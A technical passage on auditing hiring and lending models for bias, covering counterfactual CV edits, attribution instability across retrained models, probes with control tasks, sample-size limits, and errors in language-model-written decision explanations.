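The result of an edit can depend on how it signals the protected attribute and on what the model is asked. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave language models from 2023 and 2024 otherwise identical CVs that signalled gender with either a first name or a neutral name followed by pronouns. For two of the models, the gap between men's and women's recommended pay was about twice as large with pronouns. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely than men to get a job offer, yet most of the models recommended lower pay for them. An audit that tested only first names and hiring decisions would have missed the differences in pay and the effect of using pronouns.

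Some edits produce implausible CVs. If an auditor changes "she" to "he" but leaves a degree from a women's college, the CV describes a very unusual applicant, and the model may react to the contradiction. Changing "husband" to "wife" in a woman's biography changes her apparent sexual orientation rather than her sex. To test the effect of sex, the auditor would have to change the pronouns, first name and spouse together. First names also complicate the test because they can suggest age and social class as well as sex or race. Using many names, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad did, reduces the influence of any one name but doesn't remove a difference that runs through the whole list.

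A photograph is harder to edit than a word, because replacing a woman's photograph in FairCVtest with a man's also changes the age, expression and lighting. An auditor could use many photographs of men and women from the same ethnic group and average the scores, so that most of these differences cancel out.

### Proxies that must change together

Testing inputs one at a time can miss a penalty. Suppose a scorer subtracts 0.3 if a biography contains "she", "women's" or both. If a woman's biography contains both, deleting either word alone doesn't change her score, because the other still triggers the penalty. An auditor would wrongly clear both words. Deleting them together raises her score by 0.3. Attributions are more informative than single edits here, since Shapley values with a reference that contains neither word assign −0.15 to each.

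The FairCVtest network could behave similarly, because both the photograph and the biography reveal the applicant's sex. Kiritchenko and Mohammad warn that changing one word may understate a system's bias, since real texts often contain several gendered words. A sensible order is to change all the suspected inputs at once and then restore them one at a time. If restoring "she" alone brings back the full penalty, that word is enough to trigger it.

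### What remains after the edit

An edit can rule out only the inputs that it changes. Barach's test, for example, can't detect the influence of a proxy that isn't on the list. A college name can signal race to a language model, and changing only first names would leave that signal in place. A useful check is to edit every suspected input for all applicants and measure the disparity again. Any remaining gap comes from the merit inputs or from proxies that the auditor missed.

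Barach's results on Adult show how large the remaining gap can be. Switching every flagged decision to its outcome after the edit raised women's selection rate from 0.078 to 0.449 times men's, and non-white people's from 0.386 to 0.582 times white people's. Both ratios are still well below four-fifths, and the test can't show how much of the remaining gap is fair.

The improvement is less encouraging than it looks because most of the rise in the ratio came from rejecting men, and relatively few women gained a place. Women make up about a third of the data. Estimates from Barach's figures suggest that the correction raised their selection rate from about 1.4% to 3.6% and lowered the men's rate from about 18% to 8%.

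### Hiring law in late 2026

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, but Barach points out that the required selection rates and impact ratios don't identify the decisions or inputs behind a disparity. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the city agency responsible for the law will enforce it more aggressively. The EU's AI Act treats CV-sorting software as high-risk, according to the European Commission's guide *AI Act*. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for such software to December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In the US case Mobley v. Workday, applicants allege that the company's screening software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening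 Tools* (2026) reports that in June a judge allowed a claim that the software can reject people because of "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday says its technology considers only job qualifications. In November it asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age claims, arguing partly that the plaintiffs' expert had declined to give an opinion on causation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is set for March 9, 2027. Rescoring the same applications with the employment gaps filled in would directly test the disability claim, but it would require access to the software.

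## How attribution audits go wrong

Attributions can mislead an auditor even when the software computes them correctly. The choice of reference input can hide a penalty, and the method for filling in absent inputs can credit an input the model ignores. Other failures come from how the model was trained, from random sampling, or from how a person interprets the result.

### Correlated inputs

Suppose a lender's model receives each applicant's income and the average house price in their postcode. Both inputs are standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The lender trains the model twice on the same data, changing only the random seed.

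| Training run | Weight on postcode | Weight on income |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Seed 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The two models' scores correlate at 0.96, and if postcode and income predict repayment equally well, the models are equally accurate. But the average size of a Shapley value in a linear model grows with the feature's weight, so by this measure postcode is about four times as important as income in the first model and about a quarter as important in the second. An auditor who flags postcode as a proxy for race whenever it outranks income would flag only the first model.

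Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of inputs can avoid this. They call a ranking faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever the model's attributions do, stable if it is the same for every model that the training could produce, and complete if it orders every pair. A stable and complete ranking must put postcode either always above income or always below it, so it is unfaithful to one of the two models.

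One result on fairness audits applies when a proxy and an innocent input are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. If their average importance over many training runs differs little compared with how much the difference varies from run to run, an audit of one trained model flags the proxy about half the time, and audits of two separately trained models disagree about half the time.

The probability is exactly half only if the average importances are equal. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between them and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the difference across training runs. If that difference follows a bell curve, the chance that a single run reverses the usual order is

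$$\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 31% for a gap of half a standard deviation, 16% for one and 2% for two. At the usual significance level, the theorem's stated condition allows gaps of almost two standard deviations, where an audit does much better than a coin flip.

The type of model affects how unevenly it divides the credit. Gradient boosting builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to use the postcode, income has less left to explain. A random forest builds its trees independently, so such accidents mostly average out across its trees. In a neural network, the random starting weights can make the model rely more on one input than the other.

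In a test on breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 gradient-boosted models and compared how they ranked features by importance. Two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of the comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. In real loan data from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, so correlation alone does not make an audit unreliable. Still, 68% of 77 public data sets had at least one correlated pair whose order changed in more than a tenth of the training runs. In a simulation of loan decisions, the main reason given to 43% of rejected applicants depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

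To detect the problem, an auditor can train several models and calculate

$$Z = \frac{|\bar d|}{s/\sqrt{M}},$$

where $M$ is the number of models, $\bar d$ is the average difference in importance between the two inputs, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models and treating the order as unsettled if $Z$ is below 1.96.

They propose averaging each input's importance over many retrained models. To get the order of two inputs wrong at most 5% of the time, an auditor needs about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models. That means three models if the gap $\Delta$ is one standard deviation $\sigma$, and about 120 if it is 0.15 standard deviations, which is roughly the gap between the two tumour measurements. With 25 models, the order of those measurements still changed 29.8% of the time, although 25 models kept reversals below 1% in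 one test on synthetic data. They report no reversals with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so every average used the same models and had to give the same order. If two inputs are equally important on average, no number of models will settle their order, and the auditor should report a tie.

### Judging one deployed model

Averaging across models describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but an auditor often has to judge one model that is already in use. For an applicant whose postcode is one standard deviation below average and whose income is one standard deviation above it, the lender's first model gives a score of −0.3 and the second gives +0.3. The average is 0, which is neither model's score. If the lender deployed the first model, the postcode lowered this applicant's score, and an audit that reported a tie would obscure that.

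Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed model's feature ranking is reproducible. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting that model's SHAP values with a warning that the ranking may change after retraining. But they go too far when they say that an audit's conclusion depends on the seed rather than on the model's actual reliance on a protected attribute. The seed helps determine how much the model relies on the postcode, and a faithful attribution measures that reliance.

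Retraining is still useful if the employer or lender allows it. It can reveal equally accurate models that rely much less on the proxy, and the lender could switch to one of them. The auditor also learns that next year's model will need its own audit, even if this year's is cleared. An auditor of a vendor's software usually can't retrain anything, but can treat the correlated inputs as one group, so that it doesn't matter how the attribution is divided among them. The auditor can then edit the postcode to see which decisions change. In the recruitment model, the photograph and the biography would be one group.

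### Sampling noise and small groups

LIME removes words at random, so two runs on the same CV and the same model can produce different explanations. If each word is present in half of the altered copies and all $n$ copies count equally, the standard error of a word's coefficient is about $2s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is now the standard deviation of the part of the score that LIME's linear model can't fit. With $s=0.1$ and 400 copies, the standard error is 0.01, so the estimate for a word whose true coefficient is −0.02 could easily be anywhere between 0 and −0.04. The word might be on LIME's short list in one run and missing from the next.

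With 5,000 copies, the standard error falls to about 0.003. But LIME gives little weight to copies far from the original, so 5,000 copies of a long biography may give only as much precision as a few hundred equally weighted ones. An auditor can repeat the explanation with different seeds, report the spread, and add copies until the list stops changing. Fixing the seed makes the output repeatable but not more accurate. Noise matters less when the auditor averages attributions over a group, because independent errors mostly cancel.

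Kernel SHAP has sampling noise too. Caraker and colleagues kept one neural network fixed and ran Kernel SHAP 20 times, each time filling in absent inputs from a different random sample of 50 people. The order was unstable for 11% of the pairs of inputs, and for 4% when the samples had 200 people. Retraining the network made 87% of the pairs unstable, so for this network sampling noise was a much smaller problem than variation between training runs.

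Averaging can't fix an explanation that fits one group worse than another. Popoola and Sheppard cite evidence that explanations are systematically worse for demographic minorities. LIME's linear model may fit a small group badly because the model being audited had few training examples from that group, so its scores there may vary irregularly. For tabular data, LIME software also usually generates altered copies of a record using statistics for the whole data set, so many of the copies look more like members of the majority. The auditor should compare how well LIME's linear model reproduces the real scores in each group. If the fit is poor for women, their attributions may understate or overstate a penalty, and scores from edited CVs are a safer guide.

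### Rankings after a fairness constraint

When an audit finds bias, the developers may retrain the model with a constraint that limits the disparity, and the old attributions may then no longer apply. Anderson and Visweswaran measured how much attributions changed in models that predict urinary tract infections in young children, reoffending, and bleeding in patients who take anticoagulants. They retrained each model with a penalty for unequal true positive or false positive rates between Black and non-Black people. Then they ranked the inputs by the average size of their SHAP values and calculated the correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means no change.

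| Model | Infection | Reoffending | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The largest change in ranking is misleading because it comes from a model that became useless. After the constraint, the neural network for infections found only 1% of the infected children, down from 52%. A model that almost never predicts an infection has nearly equal error rates for every group. The random forest for reoffending is a better example because its accuracy fell only from 0.74 to 0.72. Its rank correlation was 0.72 for Black defendants and 0.87 for the others, so its explanations changed more for Black defendants.

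Anderson and Visweswaran also mark many of the rankings as significantly different, including one with a correlation of 0.93. They misread the test, whose null hypothesis was that the old and new rankings were uncorrelated. Failing to reject that hypothesis with only seven inputs is no evidence that the rankings differ. More seriously, they report no comparison with models retrained without the constraint. Retraining alone can reorder the inputs, as the work on correlated inputs shows. An auditor should therefore repeat the whole audit on the new model and, where possible, compare that model with one retrained without the constraint before concluding that the constraint caused the change.

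### Low attribution to sex

A low attribution to sex is neither sufficient nor necessary for fair outcomes between groups. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons.

It isn't sufficient because proxies can carry the same information, as they do in the Biased recruitment network, which never receives the applicant's sex.

A fair model need not have zero attribution for sex, because it may have to use sex to produce equal outcomes. Suppose that past assessors marked every woman down by ten points, and that a model takes their marks and adds ten points for women. Sex would have a large attribution in this model because the model uses it to remove the unfairness. Without the correction, the attribution would be zero and the women would be ten points behind. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests, where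 richer students can afford coaching and can retake the exam, so the same score may predict different success at college for different groups. Such a correction may be unlawful for a US employer, since US law can treat any use of a protected attribute as disparate treatment.

An auditor can't interpret the size of an attribution without knowing its sign and the disparity in outcomes. A large positive attribution to sex for women means something different from a large negative one, and averaging absolute values hides the difference.

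### Leads and certificates

Deck and colleagues examined 175 papers from 2016 onwards that made claims about explainable AI and fairness, and sorted the claims into seven types. The broadest was that explanations help achieve fairness. Others were that explanations help people report unfairness, find its sources or reduce it, and the rest concerned people's judgements and perceptions of fairness. The claims were often vague about which kind of fairness they meant and who would benefit, and many did not match what the methods could do. The researchers' main objection is to using explanations as a "fairness proof", partly because whoever writes the report chooses what to disclose. A developer can even build a discriminatory model whose explanations show no sign of discrimination. The database search dates from September 2022, so the survey covers little of the more recent work, but this objection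 doesn't depend on any particular method.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods* (Vale, El-Sharif and Ali, 2022) examines whether findings from such methods could meet the definitions in EU non-discrimination law. It concludes that the methods are often useful but can't guarantee their own findings, so nobody should rely on them alone to guarantee fair outcomes. It also argues that the law is inadequate for algorithmic decisions.

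An attribution does not establish either of the two main legal categories of discrimination, direct and indirect, which correspond roughly to disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law. A counterfactual edit is closer to the evidence needed for direct discrimination, and a selection ratio is closer to that needed for indirect discrimination, though an employer can defend a rule that has a sufficient justification.

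Popoola and Sheppard call post-hoc methods "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model reasons fairly. They argue that data can't establish this without assumptions about what causes what.

These objections are strong when auditors treat attributions as proof, but much weaker when they use them to choose what to test. If an attribution wrongly points to the word "children", the auditor loses the time it takes to edit some CVs. If the auditor wrongly clears the word because its attribution is low, rejected applicants suffer for the mistake. There is also good evidence that attributions can help auditors choose what to test, since the toxic comment predictions that Wang and colleagues flagged by attribution changed far more than the others when the group word changed.

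### How people judge explanations

Even an accurate explanation may not lead its reader to the right conclusion. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested this with 160 online workers in the United States. The workers judged a simple model that predicted reoffending and used race as an input. Half of them saw predictions from a model trained on the original data, and half from one trained on data processed to reduce racial bias. Each person received one of four kinds of explanation:

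- the weight of every input in the model (global)
- the share of training cases with the predicted outcome, for each category of each input (global)
- the changes that would reverse this prediction, such as a different race (local)
- the share of identical or similar training cases with the same outcome (local)

"Global" here means a description of the whole model's weights or data, not of its layers.

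Each participant rated the fairness of six predictions on a seven-point scale. Changing only the defendant's race would have reversed two of them. People rated these two as less fair than the others, and the difference was larger with local explanations. The clearest contrast was between the list of changes that would reverse the prediction and the list of weights (p = 0.02). The overall interaction between explanation type and case type was only marginally significant. The result is unsurprising, because one of the local explanations showed people directly that a different race would have changed the prediction.

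Readers' prior views also affected how they reacted to the same sentence about race. About a third of them considered it fair or neutral to use race in predicting crime, and this group did not rate the model trained on the original data as less fair than the other one. Global explanations gave more confidence to people who already trusted machine learning. Auditors should therefore state in their report which standard they applied and whether the model met it, rather than leave readers to decide from an explanation whether the model is fair.

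The experiment also made the unfair cases easy to encounter. In the test data, only 23 of 1,015 predictions depended on race, so someone who read six explanations at random would have about a 13% chance of seeing at least one such case. Local explanations can expose this unfairness only if somebody selects the right cases. Systematically editing every case can find them.

### Explanations written by language models

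Many applicants can't interpret a SHAP value of +0.135, so some developers use language models to turn attributions into prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five language models on this task. The study used 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four data sets, on credit, employment, secondary school and law school. Each prompt contained the person's profile and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. One version of the prompt included the protected attributes, another omitted them, and a third changed the value of one. The prediction models had never used these attributes.

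Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the direction of an input's effect correctly 98.6% of the time, and GPT-4o mini only 71.2%. Most errors presented a point in the applicant's favour as a reason for rejection. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always helped, but GPT-4o mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. This error did not depend on the applicant's sex, but it harmed women more because 53% of them had this much experience, compared with 26% of men. As a result, GPT-4o mini gave the correct direction for the most important input to only 37% of the women, compared with 70% of the men.

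Withholding the protected attributes does not fix such errors, because ordinary inputs trigger them. It can even make them more frequent. GPT-4o mini replaced an employee's real value for outside job offers with the most common value among the accepted employees in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included the protected attributes, and in 20 when the prompt omitted them.

More accurate models had a different problem, which was that their explanations changed with the race or gender given in the prompt. In the law school data, 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations for non-white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%. The statement was true, but it took up space in explanations limited to 250 words. Explanations for non-white applicants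 mentioned 14.7% of the less important inputs when the prompt included their race and 28.0% when it didn't. GPT-4.1 also changed its tone, writing less positively about girls' school results when the prompt described the girls as boys.

Only the two most accurate models produced no significant disparities, and only when the protected attributes were withheld. With about 100 cases per data set, smaller differences could have gone unnoticed. Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend auditing this step separately, using all three versions of the prompt, because a fair model and a correct attribution can still lead to an unfair explanation. A simple safeguard is to extract each stated reason and compare its direction with the sign of the SHAP value before the applicant receives the letter. This would prevent a letter from telling a woman that she was denied a promotion because of her experience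 when her experience had raised her score.

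## Testing whether a layer encodes a protected attribute

Attributions and edits start from the inputs, so they can miss a proxy that nobody recognises. An auditor with access to the network's internals can also train a probe, a small classifier that tests whether a layer encodes the protected attribute, whichever inputs that information came from.

### Training and testing a probe

1. Run the finished network on people whose group the auditor knows, and save one layer's representation of each person.
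2. Train a simple classifier to predict the group from the representations of most of these people.
3. Test the classifier on the others.
4. Compare its accuracy with guessing, and with its accuracy on a control task that uses made-up labels.

The usual classifier is logistic regression. It estimates the probability that a person belongs to the group as

$$P(z=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

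where $h$ is the representation, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. For the 40-unit layer of the recruitment network, training the probe means fitting 40 weights and one constant. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The recruitment network has only two hidden layers after its three sources of information are combined, but a language model has dozens. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, probed every layer of two small language models for gender, race, religion and age. When only some of the sentences mentioned a group, the last layer was never the best one to probe. Using the best layer instead raised the AUC by 0.009 to 0.060, and in five of eight cases the best layer was the first or second. The best of thirty results will look good partly by luck, so an auditor who tries many layers should choose one using part of the data and report its accuracy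 on another part.

The probe must be tested on people who were not in its training data. If an auditor has made two versions of the same CV, both must go in the training set or both in the test set. Otherwise the probe can score well by recognising a CV from its training data.

The accuracy of guessing depends on the group sizes. If 80% of the applicants are men, a classifier that always answers "man" is right 80% of the time. The auditor can instead use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for men and for women, or AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing whatever the group sizes. Accuracy also varies by chance, especially in small test sets. With 100 test people in two equal groups, the accuracy of guessing has a standard deviation of 5 points, so a result of 58% is weak evidence that the layer encodes the attribute. With 4,800 people, the standard deviation is 0.7 points.

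### Control tasks

A flexible probe with plenty of training data can learn almost anything from a representation that preserves its input, so high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned more than what the network learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this by training the same probe on a task with random labels.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" studied ELMo, a language model that computes a representation of each word in a sentence. The real task was to label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control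 task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large neural network is also very good at memorising, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probe raised selectivity and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, a common way to restrain neural networks by switching off random units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

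This control needs adapting for CVs. A probe can score well on it by memorising words, because the same words recur in the training and test sentences, but the applicants in the test set are all new. If an auditor gave each applicant a random label, the probe would score 50% on the test set however much it had memorised. The auditor therefore has to assign the random labels to something that applicants share, such as an occupation, a college or a first name.

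*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea in two ways that would also work for CVs. Its probes predict whether a representation from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model solve a problem. Representations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives all representations at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among representations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between the representations and their labels.

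In a set of CVs, an auditor could shuffle the sex labels within each occupation. Suppose half the applicants are nurses, 80% of them women, and half are surgeons, 30% of them women. A probe that detects only occupation can predict "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon, and it will be right 75% of the time with either the real or the shuffled labels. If the probe trained on the real labels reaches 77%, only 2 points come from anything beyond occupation.

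*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to Hewitt and Liang's design. Their control task always gives "love" the same label, although in English it can be a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation and the task hardly resembles language. Shuffling within occupations is less open to this objection because it keeps the real proportions of men and women. Control tasks are still standard practice, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, recommends them largely unchanged.

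A control task measures what the probe can memorise. It doesn't show whether the layer encodes the attribute because of training, since even a layer with random weights passes on much of the information in its input. Probing an untrained copy of the network gives a baseline for how well the attribute can be predicted without training the network.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe can detect an attribute only if a weighted sum of the layer's numbers separates the groups. Suppose a layer has two units that are either both high or both low for every woman, while exactly one is high for every man. Neither unit is informative alone, and no weighted sum of the two separates men from women, but a small neural network could separate them easily.

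Which probe to use should therefore depend on what comes after the layer. If only a linear formula follows, a linear probe is a reasonable test, because the formula can't give men and women different average scores unless some weighted sum of the layer's outputs differs on average between them. The recruitment network has a non-linear 20-unit layer after the 40-unit one, so it could use a pattern that a linear probe misses.

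*FairSplit* (2026) divides a representation into one part meant to hold the protected attribute and a "fair" part meant to be free of it. On features from CLIP, a pre-trained image model, a linear probe predicted the attribute from the fair part with only 50–64% balanced accuracy, but a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units recovered it in every setting. A linear classifier trained on the fair part is therefore much less able to use the attribute than a deeper one.

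But nonlinear probes need more data. Hai and Li compared three kinds of probe in 72 tests on language models, with 300 sentences in each test. Linear probes detected the group in 69 tests, small neural networks in 53, and support vector machines with curved boundaries in 46. At that sample size, the extra flexibility lowered the detection rate. It makes sense to start with a linear probe and add nonlinear ones when it finds nothing or someone claims to have removed the attribute.

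### Sex and ethnicity in the recruitment network

Peña and colleagues trained support vector machines (SVMs), random forests and neural networks as probes on the 40-unit layer of FairCVtest. The table gives their accuracy on the validation profiles. Guessing would be right 50% of the time for sex and 33% for ethnicity.

| Attribute and probe | Neutral | Biased | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex: SVM | 65.04% | 89.50% | 54.13% |
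| Sex: random forest | 62.25% | 88.46% | 51.94% |
| Sex: neural network | 63.92% | 86.37% | 52.94% |
| Ethnicity: SVM | 54.13% | 76.40% | 48.85% |
| Ethnicity: random forest | 51.94% | 75.88% | 48.13% |
| Ethnicity: neural network | 50.29% | 74.31% | 49.71% |

The three probes work very differently but agree to within about 4 points, so the results don't depend much on the choice of classifier. (Two figures for ethnicity in the Neutral scenario, 54.13% and 51.94%, are identical to two for sex in the Agnostic scenario. That would be an odd coincidence, so one pair may be a copying error, though the neural network's results are similar to both.)

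The Neutral network was trained on merit scores, and its shortlist was close to parity, with a selection ratio of about 0.93. The best probe still predicted applicants' sex from the network's 40-unit layer with 65% accuracy, which is about 20 standard deviations above chance for 4,800 profiles. An auditor who treated any attribute that a probe can predict as discrimination would therefore judge this network discriminatory, even though its outcomes are nearly equal.

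The layer carries some information about sex, which is unsurprising because the photographs and biographies are full of it and nothing in the training rewarded the network for removing it. Suppose a layer has only two units, where $h_1$ measures merit and $h_2$ is 1 for women and 0 for men. One network computes its score as $h_1$, and another as $h_1 - 0.2h_2$. A probe identifies sex perfectly in both networks because the layer is the same, but only the second network penalises women. Near-parity on the shortlist doesn't prove that the Neutral network ignores sex either, because it could raise some women's scores and lower others', as long as the effects roughly cancel.

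Comparing the Neutral and Biased networks is more informative than either result alone because they receive the same inputs. The rise in accuracy from 65.04% to 89.50% must therefore come from the training scores, apart from some variation between training runs. Retaining information about sex helps a network reproduce a penalty against women. The Neutral network seems to have discarded much of this information before the layer, since Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys could predict sex from the original biographies and competencies with 96.9% to 99.5% accuracy. An auditor of a real employer's network cannot compare it with a Neutral version, because nobody has the merit scores needed to train one.

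Peña and colleagues describe the accuracy for sex in the Agnostic scenario as almost random, but 54.13% is nearly six standard deviations above guessing in a sample this large. Accuracy for ethnicity is harder to judge by eye because there are three groups. Measured as a share of the distance from guessing to perfect accuracy, the SVM's result for ethnicity falls only from 31% in the Neutral scenario to 23% in the Agnostic scenario, while its result for sex falls from 30% to 8%.

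The remaining signs of ethnicity could come from the competencies or from the altered face numbers. Probing the two separately would settle the question.

Peña and colleagues report no control task. A control task based on occupation would be useful because women make up half of each job sector but not necessarily half of each occupation. For example, the health-care sector combines nurses, surgeons and physicians, so some of the Neutral network's 65% could come from recognising nurses.

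### When only some texts reveal the group

Hai and Li describe an auditor who probes the same language model for gender three times and gets different results because the texts and sample sizes differ. On matched pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the probe's AUC is 1.0. On a realistic collection in which 70% of sentences mention no group, it is 0.70. On 100 sentences with even fewer gender markers, it is 0.55, which could easily be due to chance.

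Their theory assumes that a share $\alpha$ of the texts carries a marker of the person's group, such as a pronoun, and that the rest carry no information about it. The representations of marked texts form two clusters, one for each group. The distance between the clusters' centres, measured in standard deviations, is $s$. Unmarked texts fall around the midpoint. The best AUC that any probe can achieve is then

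$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The formula follows from the meaning of AUC, the chance that a probe correctly ranks a random man and a random woman. Both of their texts are marked with probability $\alpha^2$, and the probe then has the full distance $s$ to work with. If only one is marked, it has half that distance. If neither is marked, it can only guess. For $s=2$ and $\alpha=0.3$, this gives

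$$0.09 \times 0.921 + 0.42 \times 0.760 + 0.245 = 0.647.$$

If every text had a marker, the same clusters would give an AUC of 0.92. When only 30% of the texts have a marker, even perfectly separated clusters can't give more than 0.755, because the probe can only perform at chance when both texts are unmarked. Under the theory's assumptions, a nonlinear probe can't exceed this limit either, because the representation doesn't contain the missing information.

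Hai and Li tested the formula on all 24 combinations of six language models and four attributes. With a marker in every sentence, the AUC rounded to 1.000 in every case, although the estimated distance between clusters ranged from about 8 to 40. A perfect score on matched pairs is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a model separates the groups. With markers in 30% of 300 sentences, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, below the predicted maximum of 0.755. They then varied the share of marked sentences and predicted each curve from one estimate of $s$, with a median error of 0.015.

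This is partly true by construction, because the researchers gave the unmarked sentences random labels, so those sentences carry no information about the label. The experiment also hardly tested the role of $s$, because $s$ was above about 6.6 in every combination, and in that range the formula depends almost entirely on $\alpha$. They do report a separate test on artificial data with smaller distances, where the formula was accurate to within 0.006.

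### When "no bias found" means that the sample was too small

If a layer carries no information about the group, the AUC on $n$ test people, half from each group, averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{3n}$. To detect an encoded attribute reliably, the best possible AUC has to exceed 0.5 by enough to stand out from this noise:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max} - 0.5 \;\ge\; \frac{z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma}}{\sqrt{3n}}.$$

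Here $\delta$ is the accepted risk of a false alarm, $\gamma$ is the accepted risk of missing a real signal, and each $z$ is the corresponding point on the normal curve. If $\delta$ is 5% and $\gamma$ is 20%, the $z$ values are 1.645 and 0.842, which add up to about 2.49. For 300 test people, the best AUC has to be at least 0.583.

The table shows how quickly the required sample grows as markers become rarer.

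| Texts with a marker | Best AUC, $s=2$ | Test people needed | Best AUC, very large $s$ | Test people needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.647 | 95 | 0.755 | 32 |
| 10% | 0.551 | 790 | 0.595 | 230 |
| 5% | 0.526 | 3,100 | 0.549 | 870 |

Suppose an auditor probes a CV model with 100 test applicants, $s$ is 2, and 10% of the CVs reveal the applicant's sex. The layer encodes sex for that 10%, but the best possible AUC is 0.551, and reliable detection with 100 people requires about 0.644. The auditor has only about a 22% chance of finding the signal. Otherwise, the auditor would report no evidence that the layer encodes sex, which would be accurate only as a statement about the sample. Hai and Li recommend reporting such a result as "underpowered" instead of "unbiased".

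They also give a shortcut for the smallest detectable share of marked texts:

$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt{n}}.$$

For $s=2$ and $n=300$ this is 14.7%, while the full formula gives 16.5%. The shortcut fails when the clusters are far apart. For $s=10$ it gives 3%, but the true figure is almost 9%, because widening the gap between marked texts does nothing for the unmarked ones. (Hai and Li give a lower threshold of 5–6% for this case, but that is for a 50% chance of detection.)

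The sample sizes in the table are minimums, because they assume an ideal probe. In tests on artificial data, learned probes needed markers to be 2 to 2.5 times as common as the theory's threshold. The sample sizes also exclude the people needed to train the probe. If the auditor pools the results of cross-validation, in which each person takes a turn in the test set, the simple formula underestimates the noise. Hai and Li multiply the noise's standard deviation by 1.4, which roughly doubles the required sample, from 790 to about 1,550 in the example. Repeating the cross-validation with five random splits doesn't provide five independent results. When Hai and Li treated the results as independent, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% gave false alarms 22% to 37% of the time.

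But they go too far in saying that no audit can detect an attribute below the threshold. The limit applies to tests that use the whole sample's AUC. Suppose $s=10$ and 15 of 300 applicants have a marker. A well-trained probe would give those 15 far more extreme scores than the rest and put nearly all of them on the correct side, which almost never happens by chance. The overall AUC would be only about 0.55 because the other 285 dilute it. An auditor who expects rare but revealing details, such as the women's rugby club, should also check the people with the most extreme probe scores.

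Real texts without an explicit marker are seldom neutral, although the theory treats them as such. Hai and Li took probes trained on sentences with gender markers and applied them to sentences that mentioned only an occupation. The probes separated occupations dominated by women from those dominated by men with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. A probe trained directly on the occupation sentences reached 1.000, and they conclude that the stereotype is fully encoded. That conclusion needs a control, because there were only 16 occupations and the data split apparently let the same occupation appear in both the training and test sentences. The probe could have memorised each occupation's label, and might have done equally well with random labels. This problem doesn't affect the results for the probes trained on gender markers.

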